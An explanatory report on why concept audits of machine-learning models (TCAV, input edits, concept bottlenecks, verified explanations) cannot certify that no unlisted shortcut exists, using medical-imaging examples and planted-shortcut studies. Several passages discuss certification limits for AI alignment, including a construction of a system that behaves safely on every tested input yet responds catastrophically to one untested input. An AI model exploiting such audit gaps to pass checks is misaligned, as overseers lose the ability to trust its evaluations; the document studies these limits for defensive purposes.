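# Why a Finite Concept Audit Cannot Certify the Absence of Unanticipated Shortcuts

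## What is a shortcut, and what does a concept audit check?

A concept audit tests whether a trained machine-learning model bases its output on properties that people can name, such as stripes on an animal, a patient's skin tone or a label on an X-ray. The auditor makes a finite list of these properties, called concepts, and tests the model on each one. People usually run an audit because they worry that a model scores well on tests for a bad reason. A clean result covers only the concepts on the list, so the model can still depend on something that nobody listed.

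In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a neural network that detects knee arthritis from radiographs, shortly before a hospital starts to use it. She does not know that the network relies on a tag that appears on the hospital's films. If most of the tagged films come from patients with arthritis, the network will score well on other films from the same source. At a clinic that tags every film, it will diagnose arthritis in every patient.

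The engineer is fictional, but there is a well-known real case of the same problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors generalize across hospital systems. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example by a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict pneumonia fairly well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", but it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

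### Shortcut, reliance and encoding

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data) but fails on data that differ systematically. Their example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. These rules give the same answers on in-distribution data, so testing on such data cannot reveal which one the network learned. It had learned location, and its performance dropped to chance once the experimenters controlled for location.

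Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that an adversary can easily disturb. Under the paper's own definition, one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model errs more towards it on pairs of inputs where the two features disagree. This definition is so broad that Li, Gai and Zhang prove that, wherever a strictly correct feature exists, every imperfect but not wholly wrong classifier has a shortcut relative to it. That breadth makes the definition less useful to an auditor, who wants to separate a shortcut such as a hospital tag from an ordinary mistake.

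Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. By this definition, a tag that always stayed correlated with arthritis would not be a shortcut. The causal definition fits knee swelling poorly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that swelling can accompany arthritis without causing it, yet few doctors would call swelling an illegitimate sign. Adebayo and colleagues ask instead whether a signal has a "meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data, and they leave that judgement to domain experts.

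In this report, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid connection to the task, so a model that relies on it fails when the cue stops predicting the label. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the output. It encodes a cue if someone can read the cue from its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, whether or not the output depends on the cue.

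Researchers measure encoding by training a probe, a second and usually simple model, to recover the cue from the activations. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, researchers trained networks to detect conditions in chest X-rays, froze the part that extracts features from the image, and trained a model on top of it to predict the patient's age. The predictions were off by 11 to 12 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained on age from the start. The disease models therefore encoded some age information. This result does not show whether they used it, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how anyone could establish this.

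Later measurements show that how well a probe recovers an attribute can differ widely from how much a classifier uses it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 230,697 chest radiographs and 24 patient attributes. Probes recovered the patient's sex with a score of 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then subtracted the linear trace of sex from the activations and retrained the classifier that detects findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart. Its score fell by less than 0.001 on the same scale. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's score by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The subtraction left some information about sex behind, since a small neural network could still recover it from the altered activations with a score of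 0.97. The researchers therefore claim only that the classifier made little linear use of sex, and they describe the measure as associational rather than causal.

The hospital tag shows how each property can hold without the others. Suppose the tag predicts arthritis in the training data, but the network crops the margins of every film before processing it. The tag is then a shortcut that the network neither encodes nor relies on. If the margins are left in, an early layer may encode the tag while the final score depends only on the joint. A probe could then distinguish tagged from untagged films, but adding a tag to a film would not change the diagnosis. Finally, suppose a network that relies on the tag is used at the clinic that tags everyone. The tag predicts nothing in that clinic's data, so it is not a shortcut there, but the network still relies on it, which causes the errors.

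A network can rely on the tag without appearing to encode it. If the output depends on the tag, the network must carry some trace of it, but a probe at any one layer may miss that trace. For example, if a late layer merges the tag and bone spurs into a single value for severity, you can't tell from a high value which of the two produced it.

### Testing a concept with an activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known procedure for auditing a finished model, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether a knee network's "severe" class depends on bone spurs, an auditor collects a set of radiographs that show spurs and a second set of random radiographs. The sets can be small. One of the paper's tests used 30 pictures per concept, gathered with a search engine.

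She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer $l$, so that each image $x$ becomes a list of numbers $f_l(x)$. Then she fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of the spur images from the rest. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the spur side. Activations at that layer move in this direction as images become more spur-like.

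Next she takes the radiographs that carry the label "severe". For each she computes how the network's raw score for that class, $h_k$, responds when the activations move a very small step along the vector:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

A positive value means a nudge towards "bone spur" raises the score for "severe". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images on which the value is positive. If the value is positive on 180 of 200 images of severe knees, the TCAV score is 0.9.

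Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so the auditor also checks for meaningless ones. She repeats the fit with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to see whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. If they do not, she discards the concept. On a network that recognises zebras, this check rejected a high score for "dotted" at one layer and kept "striped".

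The TCAV score records whether a concept raises the class score on each image, but not by how much. A concept that raises it slightly on every image gets 1.0, the same as one that dominates the decision. TCAV also nudges activations inside the network, and there may be no real radiograph that would produce the nudged activations. It therefore approximates reliance and needs checking against more direct evidence. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues checked it using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption named the right class, and then tested each on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high without the captions, and the TCAV score for the image itself was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy and score rose together as the captions became less reliable. The scores tracked what the networks used,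 but the experiment was small and the experimenters already knew to test for captions.

### Editing the input, and building the concepts in

A more direct audit changes the concept in the input and watches the output. It needs no access to activations, and it applies the definition of reliance almost word for word. Adebayo and colleagues express the result as a "spurious score". They take images that lack the tag and that the model does not already assign to the class that went with the tag in training. They paste the tag in and count the share of images that now land in that class:

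$$P\big[\,\text{prediction for } x \text{ with tag} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \neq j\,\big]$$

Here $j$ is the class paired with the tag. They treat a model as dependent on the signal if its value is above 0.85, and as normal if its value stays below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tried. They needed this measure to confirm that a model had learned the shortcut they deliberately tried to train into it.

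The method depends on edits that change only one thing, because if an edit changes two, the auditor cannot tell which of them affected the output. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray is easy, but narrowing the gap in a knee joint without altering the bone around it is much harder.

In some fields, inputs can be edited in ways known to leave the right answer unchanged. Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict, from numerical features of an optimisation problem, which of two search algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values while preserving their order should not change a sound model's predictions. A model with all the usual features explained 85% of the variation in the original test problems but only 23% in the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect explained 45% in both.

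A concept bottleneck model builds named concepts into the network. In the version that Koh and colleagues studied, a first part $g$ predicts the concepts from the image $x$, and a second part $f$ predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. They trained such models on 36,369 knee X-rays to predict a four-level grade of arthritis, scored from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts that included bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The restriction did not reduce accuracy, as the typical error was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network.

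A radiologist can audit a model of this kind by overwriting a predicted concept and checking whether the grade changes, for example by setting the bone spur to absent and seeing whether the model still grades the knee as severe. Replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, so the grade does respond to them. An ordinary network has no predicted concepts to overwrite. Probes recovered the ten concepts from it less accurately, and Koh and colleagues note that even a concept that a probe can read may have no effect on the prediction.

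A bottleneck passes everything through ten named values, but other information can still influence the grade because the values don't always match their names. In one variant, training put too little weight on getting the concepts right, and the value labelled "bone spur" no longer measured bone spurs accurately. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. A concept's score can also carry information beyond whether the concept is present. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) discusses this as leakage.

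### Who writes the list, and what the result looks like

The concepts usually come from domain experts. The ten in the knee study are the signs that radiologists assess when they grade arthritis. For a model that estimates a child's age from a hand radiograph, Adebayo and colleagues chose six regions that a radiologist would inspect, including the wrist and the finger joints. A board-certified radiologist marked up 325 images for each concept. They say the choice of which concepts to test is "up to the practitioner".

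It is cheaper to ask a language model for candidate concepts, such as what one would expect to see on an X-ray of a badly arthritic knee. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that pipelines that obtain concepts without expert annotation need concepts that people can put into words and general-purpose models that understand the domain, and a specialised task may have neither.

A TCAV audit typically ends in a bar chart for one class. Each concept has a bar between 0 and 1, often one per layer, and an asterisk marks those that failed the significance test. Many results are reassuring, such as a strong effect of "red" on fire engines, but Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network.

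Their medical example shows what an expert can do with such a chart. The model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high. This fitted the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight it gave the aneurysms.

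Other audits show how concepts combine. *Cause and Effect* (2021) describes a method that arranges named concepts into a hierarchy. For photographs of scenes, it produces a decision tree showing which combinations of concepts lead a classifier to the label "zen garden" and which concepts rule it out. The same method was used on 16,249 knee radiographs to examine an ordinary network against clinical concepts.

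A clean report on the engineer's knee network would include a chart with high bars for bone spurs and joint narrowing, and low bars for the irrelevant cues the auditor thought to include. Adebayo and colleagues note that each bar comes from a separate test. The bar for bone spurs depends on the spur images and their comparison set. The chart has a bar for the hospital tag only if someone has collected tagged films and tested for it.

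## Why does a clean result on every listed concept leave other reliance open?

With a clean report on her knee network, the engineer would like to conclude that it uses no shortcut. Her reasoning would have to go like this:

1. Each test supports a claim about one concept, for example that the network does not rely on the patient's sex.
2. Together, the tests support the claim that the network relies on no shortcut on the list.
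3. Every shortcut the network could rely on is on the list.
4. So the network relies on no shortcut.

To conclude from clean results that the model relies on no shortcuts, the auditor must assume that the list is complete, and none of the tests shows whether it is. A test for sex would give the same result whether or not the auditor had left the hospital tag off the list. Adding a test for age lengthens the list but gives no evidence about what is still missing.

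*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for models that analyze brain scans. Sex, age and income may all score highly for a model that detects a brain disease, and the model may still rely on something else. Scores for individual concepts cannot reveal this, because none of them measures how much the listed concepts account for together.

Finding one shortcut takes much less evidence than ruling all of them out. If pasting a tag on a single film changes the network's diagnosis, that shows the network relies on the tag. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the same imbalance in software security. In logic, "This program has an exploit" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, a claim that something exists, so one working exploit proves it. "This program is safe" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, a claim about every possible input,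 and each passed test covers only its own input. Passing a finite list of tests proves such a claim only if we know that the list is complete. A real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but nobody could carry it out for billions of bits.

### Two models with the same audit

Suppose the knee network computes its raw score for "severe" from three properties of a film:

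$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{shape} + 0 \times \text{texture} + w \times \text{tag}$$

Shape is positive if the joint has the narrowed outline of arthritis and negative if it looks healthy. Texture measures how grainy the bone looks. Tag is 1 if the film has the hospital tag and 0 otherwise. The network converts a score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

The auditor's list contains shape and texture. She measures how the score responds to a small step along each concept's direction, and gets 2 for shape and 0 for texture. Neither result depends on the weight $w$, so she gets the same two numbers from a model with $w = 0$ and a model with $w = 5$. Editing the films would not distinguish the models either, because raising the shape value by one and leaving the tag alone raises the score by 2 in both.

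An untagged film of a healthy knee with a shape value of −1 gets a score of −2 from both models, which is a probability of 0.12. Pasting a tag on the film leaves the first model's score unchanged but raises the second model's score to 3 and its probability to 0.95.

| | Model with $w = 0$ | Model with $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Measured response to shape | 2 | 2 |
| Measured response to texture | 0 | 0 |
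| Probability of "severe", film without tag | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of "severe", same film with tag | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The example assumes that the auditor's concept directions are free of the tag, but in practice she estimates each direction from example films. If the films of narrowed joints carry the tag more often than the comparison films, the direction she labels "shape" will tilt towards the tag. If each step along that direction adds 1 to shape and 0.2 to tag, the measured response is $2 + 0.2w$, which is 2 for the first model and 3 for the second.

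The two results now differ, but she has only one of the models, and a 3 looks the same as the result from a network that gives more weight to shape. A TCAV score would not change, since it depends only on whether the response is positive. If the texture direction tilts instead, she will wrongly conclude that the model relies on texture.

In practice, the direction estimated for a concept can tilt toward features that occur with it. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network on synthetic images in which only triangles were ever red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave a high score to "red" as well as to "striped" and "triangle". The class did not depend on colour, and the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it is unlikely to have used red. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that directions taken from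 linear classifiers often separate a concept accurately while relying heavily on features correlated with it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) estimates the direction from the pattern the concept leaves in the activations, which aligned better with the true direction in its tests.

Rane and colleagues compare the problem to omitted-variable bias in statistics, where variables in a regression absorb the effect of a correlated variable that was left out. They audited a skin-cancer model on images in which a microscope artefact often accompanied melanoma. The model had never seen the artefact in training, so it could not have learned to use it, but a linear probe still gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance.

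A missing concept can therefore affect the scores of the listed ones, sometimes in informative ways. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes a method that ranks concepts by how well they explain a model's errors. The researchers removed the concept responsible for the errors from a bank of 168 and ran the method again on 50 mistakes per case. For a model that had learned to associate dogs with beds, the top five concepts were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". An auditor could probably infer from these that the missing concept was "bed". But the method started from known mistakes. The bank also contained many items of bedroom furniture, whereas a list of clinical signs of arthritis contains nothing so closely related to a hospital tag.

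*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that a shortcut can alter a network's explanations even for images of unrelated classes that do not contain the shortcut. People could see no obvious sign of this in the heatmaps, but a trained classifier could use them to tell, almost without error, which networks had the shortcut. Concept-based explanations gave the weakest signal, though still better than chance. Two trained networks therefore need not produce identical reports, unlike the two models in the example. But the classifier needed prior knowledge of how the shortcut affects explanations, which an auditor with one network and an unknown shortcut does not have. Adebayo and colleagues left a signal out of their concept set and could not detect reliance on it by directly comparing the scores of the remaining concepts.

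The example is also easier than a real network because the score is a simple weighted sum. Most methods that divide a model's output among its input features would recover $w$ from such a sum, provided that the tag is one of the features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail for richer models, including reasonably complex neural networks. Their theorem covers methods, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the features do not interact. For any such method, there are pairs of models for which it gives a feature the same share on a given input, even though the models respond to changes in that feature in completely different ways. A share of zero for the tag would therefore not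 show that the network ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model many times, which an auditor can do only for a feature she has thought of.

### Agarwal's theorems

Agarwal (2026) generalizes the argument in *No Certificate for Alignment*, examining whether any procedure can certify that an AI system behaves acceptably over an open-ended range of inputs. Agarwal calls a procedure sound if it never certifies an unacceptable system, complete if it certifies every acceptable one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. One of the paper's two main theorems states that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete.

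A tractable procedure can make only finitely many queries. For any finite set of queries, there is an acceptable system and an unacceptable one that give the same answers, so the procedure must reach the same verdict on both. It therefore either certifies the unacceptable system or rejects the acceptable one, which means it cannot be both sound and complete.

Agarwal illustrates this with a family of simple systems. Each takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if $x$ is greater than a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. A system is acceptable if it returns 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A system with threshold 0.04 is acceptable and one with 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so only a query in that range can distinguish them.

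This family also yields a number. With $n$ queries, the range from 0 to 1 splits into at most $n+1$ gaps, and at least one gap is $1/(n+1)$ wide or wider. Suppose the line between acceptable and unacceptable thresholds runs through the middle of that gap. A sound procedure must then reject every system whose threshold lies in the gap, including the acceptable half. It wrongly rejects acceptable systems over a stretch of at least

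$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

For nine queries this is 5% of the range, and for 999 it is 0.05%.

How much this proves depends on the assumptions. Agarwal derives the indistinguishable pair only for the threshold systems. For all others, the general theorem assumes that such a pair exists, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. The assumption is plausible for large networks. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) constructs a suitable pair by taking a system that behaves safely on every tested input and giving it a catastrophic response to one untested input. The system only has to distinguish that input from the tested ones. This construction shows that a bad system could pass, but not how often training produces one. The two knee models are a less contrived pair, because ordinary training on films where the tag predicts arthritis can give the tag a positive weight.

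The numerical bound also depends on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls, and Agarwal places it after the queries are fixed. Someone who knows that the line is at 0.05 needs only one query, at $x = 0.05$. If the answer is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is acceptable. If the answer is 0, the threshold is 0.05 or higher, and only a system at exactly 0.05 would be misjudged. Similarly, one tagged film would expose the tag if the engineer knew to try it.

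The proof also assumes that the procedure learns about the system only from its answers. Anyone who could read the threshold in the code would need no queries. Agarwal's other theorem covers procedures that can inspect the system itself. It shows that deciding whether a property holds on every input is NP-hard for ordinary feedforward networks, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For architectures that can simulate any computer program, no method can decide it in every case. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and numerical precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

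These results concern whole classes of systems and leave open whether someone can prove a property of one particular network. A concept audit falls between the cases the two theorems cover, since the auditor looks inside the network but reads only part of it. Mahran (2026) shows in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an interpretability probe can prove a distinction is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation it reads.

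### When a finite audit is enough

One way to make a list complete is to restrict the model's inputs. Suppose the knee model takes no image, only ten yes-or-no findings that a radiologist types in. It has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible inputs, and an auditor can run them all. A hospital tag could affect the model's output only by influencing what the radiologist enters.

Cropping the margins of every film similarly removes everything in them, including marks that nobody has noticed. Tanaka and colleagues did something comparable when they restricted a model to features that stretching the data cannot affect. In each case, the designer does not have to name the cues being removed. Kang and Kim make a parallel point about sandboxes, the closed environments in which people run untrusted programs. If the ways out are finite and can be listed, checking each one settles whether a program can escape,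 and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the system in use.

Leakage prevents many concept bottleneck models from meeting this condition, although they appear to meet it too. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) notes that the named values can carry hidden information about the label.

The other way is a mathematical proof that covers all the inputs in some range without testing them one by one. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define a set $S$ of input features as sufficient for a prediction if nothing outside the set can change it. Formally, if $x$ is the input and $B(x)$ is a range of allowed variations around it, then

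$$\text{class}(x_S;\, \tilde{x}_{\bar S}) = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x)$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the rest take any values that the range allows.

A toy network with three inputs illustrates the method. For the input (0, 1, 1), it scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. Now suppose the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first varies between 0 and 1. One hidden unit adds the inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying the hidden units' ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Because these ranges do not overlap, no value of the first input between 0 and 1 can change the prediction.

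For the knee network, an auditor could fix the pixels that show the joint and try to prove that the diagnosis stays the same whatever values the margin pixels take. If the proof succeeds, no mark in the margin, such as a hospital tag, can change the diagnosis of that film, even if nobody anticipated the mark. She only has to list the evidence she permits, because the proof covers all the other pixels. It would not rule out reliance on a cue within the permitted pixels, such as a faint pattern that one make of scanner leaves across the joint.

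She also has to keep the permitted set small because, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out, the set of all features is always sufficient but uninformative. Finding the smallest sufficient set is intractable for neural networks in general.

Proofs of this kind still take a lot of computing time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed them for small images of handwritten digits. The proofs took an average of 21 seconds per image for a network with 20 internal activations. For a network with about 230,000, they took an average of 74 minutes and left an average of 249 of the 784 pixels undecided, even though its developers had trained it to resist small changes. The proofs for the larger network allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.25. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a white tag on a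 black margin can change it by up to 1, which is outside the range those proofs covered.

Agarwal found a similar limit with a network of only 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to return at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, and a fast proof method confirmed this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region. For the whole region, the method could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. The network may still meet the 0.5 requirement everywhere, since fast methods of this kind give conservative bounds.

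Even a successful proof rests on conditions that it does not itself establish. Kang and Kim list four:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
- The underlying mathematical theory is consistent.
- The formal statement expresses what people mean by safety.
- The model in the proof matches the system in use.

For shortcuts, the hardest part is likely to be the formal statement. "No margin pixel changes the diagnosis" is easy to state formally, but "the network uses only valid evidence" first needs a formal definition of valid evidence.

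### Is this only the ordinary limit of induction?

Someone might object that all empirical knowledge has this gap. No finite number of observations proves a general claim, yet people rely on drug trials and crash tests. On this view, anyone who faults a concept audit for being finite is asking for a certainty that no test can provide.

The objection would hold if an audit were like a random sample. If an inspector draws 300 films at random from a hospital's archive and the network gets them all right, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on that archive is below about 1%. She can say this because she knows which population she sampled and how likely each film was to be drawn. A sampling frame is the list from which a sample is drawn.

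If a network passes on all 20 concepts in an audit, the auditor cannot infer that it would pass on 95% of the rest, because the 20 are not a representative sample. Nobody has a complete list of the cues a network might use, or even a settled way to count them. A hospital tag, a white rectangle and a bright upper corner could be one cue or three. The auditor also listed the concepts that occurred to her instead of choosing at random, so her list leaves out the shortcuts she most needs to find, which are those she did not anticipate.

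Sampling films at random does not rule out reliance on unlisted concepts. The inspector's 1% applies only to the hospital's own archive, not to a clinic that tags every film. In the archive, the tag still correlates with arthritis, so a network that relies on the tag could easily meet the 1%.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes three tasks in auditing models that may reveal protected records: finding a single leak, estimating the share of records that leak, and certifying that no permitted prompt produces a leak. Random sampling can estimate that share within a stated margin. A concept audit searches for single cases, one listed cue at a time, so a clean result neither estimates how common shortcuts are nor certifies that there are none.

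The objection is right that the missing premise need not be certain, since background knowledge can make it more or less likely that a list is complete. If radiologists had audited fifty knee networks with the same list, and every shortcut later found in those networks had been on it, the engineer would have some reason to trust the list for the fifty-first. Her confidence in the list would come entirely from the record of those fifty networks and not from her own chart.

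## Do auditors find a shortcut that nobody told them about?

To test whether auditors miss unlisted shortcuts in practice, researchers plant a shortcut in a model without telling the auditor. They alter the training images so that a cue of their choice predicts the label, check that the trained model relies on it, and then see whether an audit reveals it. Adebayo and colleagues did this for the engineer's problem, and several later studies respond to their work or reuse their design.

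### A tag, a stripe and a blur

They used three tasks: placing a child in one of five age groups from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. For each task, they planted three cues in separate models: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur applied to the background. They classed the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. In the hand task, the cue was always paired with children who had not reached puberty.

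A model trained on data with an added cue does not always learn to use it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), models learned to rely on a background sound in four pairings, such as birds with wind, but a model trained on dogs with clocks showed no sign of doing so. Adebayo and colleagues checked for this using each model's spurious score, which measures how often adding the cue changes a prediction to the paired class. They compared reliant models (scores above 0.85) with normal ones (below 0.1).

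They then tested each explanation method in three ways. For a known cue, they gave images containing the cue to a model that relied on it and checked whether the explanation pointed to the cue. For an unknown cue, they used only images without it and compared the explanations of reliant and normal models. If the two look alike, they can't alert a person who has never thought of the cue. To test for false alarms, they gave both kinds of model images containing the cue. If the explanations look the same here, they would wrongly suggest that the normal model relies on the cue.

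### With the cue on the list, and without it

TCAV explains a model with a set of concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores of reliant and normal models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which estimates whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. When the cue itself was among the concepts, the test separated the models for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. When they compared only the scores for other concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the test did not separate the models for any of the three cues.

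Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and a short list of clinical concepts gives such a test few chances to find one. This limitation hardly matters to the engineer, because she has no normal counterpart to compare her network with.

Adding the blur to an image changed the prediction to the paired class more than 85% of the time, so these models clearly relied on it, yet TCAV did not detect it. An auditor who suspects a cue and can add it to images should therefore test it that way, and not trust a concept score alone.

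TCAV did not implicate the tag in models that ignored it, but a later test of similar scores did find false alarms. Rane and colleagues planted a microscope artefact in a skin-cancer model's training images, then audited the model for a timestamp that appeared in none of them. Scores based on concept activation vectors should therefore have been zero. As the researchers changed how often the timestamp accompanied the microscope artefact in the audit images, one version of the score stayed at about 9% of the total importance, while the classic version varied between 0.5% and 11%. These are not quite TCAV scores, but they come from the same kind of vector. The false-alarm rate seems to depend a good deal on the images the auditor uses.

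Adebayo and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it affects the output. They scored the similarity between pairs of heatmaps, where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance and above 0.75 means strong resemblance. On tagged hand radiographs, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. When the shortcut was blur, the scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. But heatmaps from normal models also marked the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so an engineer who sees the tag marked cannot safely conclude that the model uses it.

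The heatmap numbers for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On untagged hand radiographs, three of the four methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 between reliant and normal models. By the paper's own scale, the heatmaps did not look much alike, which should count in the methods' favour. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. They may well be right, since two heatmaps can differ for many reasons without suggesting a tag to anyone, but the score alone cannot establish this.

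The last method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. To find the shortcut, the auditor has to start from a tagged film and notice that the top-ranked training films are tagged too. Adebayo and colleagues also computed a common quality score for such rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class. The score rose when the model relied on a shortcut, so an auditor who used only this score would have trusted the faulty model more.

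### Warned and unwarned people

These measures replace the auditor with a formula. To see what people do, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw a heatmap, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The median ratings were:

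| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. The warning alone did not help, since participants who were warned but saw no explanations gave the faulty model a 4.

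The unwarned participants did rate the faulty model lower when they had heatmaps or TCAV scores, giving it a 3 and the normal model a 4. Something in the explanations may have bothered them, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would not withdraw a model over it. Thirty of the participants were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Professional auditors with more time might do better, but we cannot estimate from this study by how much.

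Domain expertise did not solve the problem in a related experiment with clinicians. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour and colleagues surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. As The Hospitalist reported, 226 of them saw explanations along with the AI's predictions. Some of the models were deliberately biased, and the on-screen explanations showed that these models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not help them recover. This experiment tested something slightly different from an audit, because the clinicians were asked to diagnose patients.

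However, in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who better understood a visual explanation of a biased model tended to trust the model less, largely because they perceived more bias. So people can react to a fault that an explanation shows clearly, but this helps little when the explanation omits the fault.

### A machine that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to the study within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly by criticizing its measures. They built an artificial heatmap method that was ideal by design, marking the stripe for a model that relied on a stripe and the object for a normal model, and another that produced pure noise. On the known-cue measure, where 1 is perfect, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the measure for unknown cues, where a high value is bad, the ideal method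 scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. The measures therefore barely distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. They also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training images, so nobody can use them to determine which kind of explanation is best.

Their alternative, the Explainer Divergence Score, measures how accurately a classifier can tell from an explanation whether the model relied on a planted cue. For each cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, and the score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is chance. The noise method scored 0.512 and the ideal heatmaps 0.823, so the new score does separate them.

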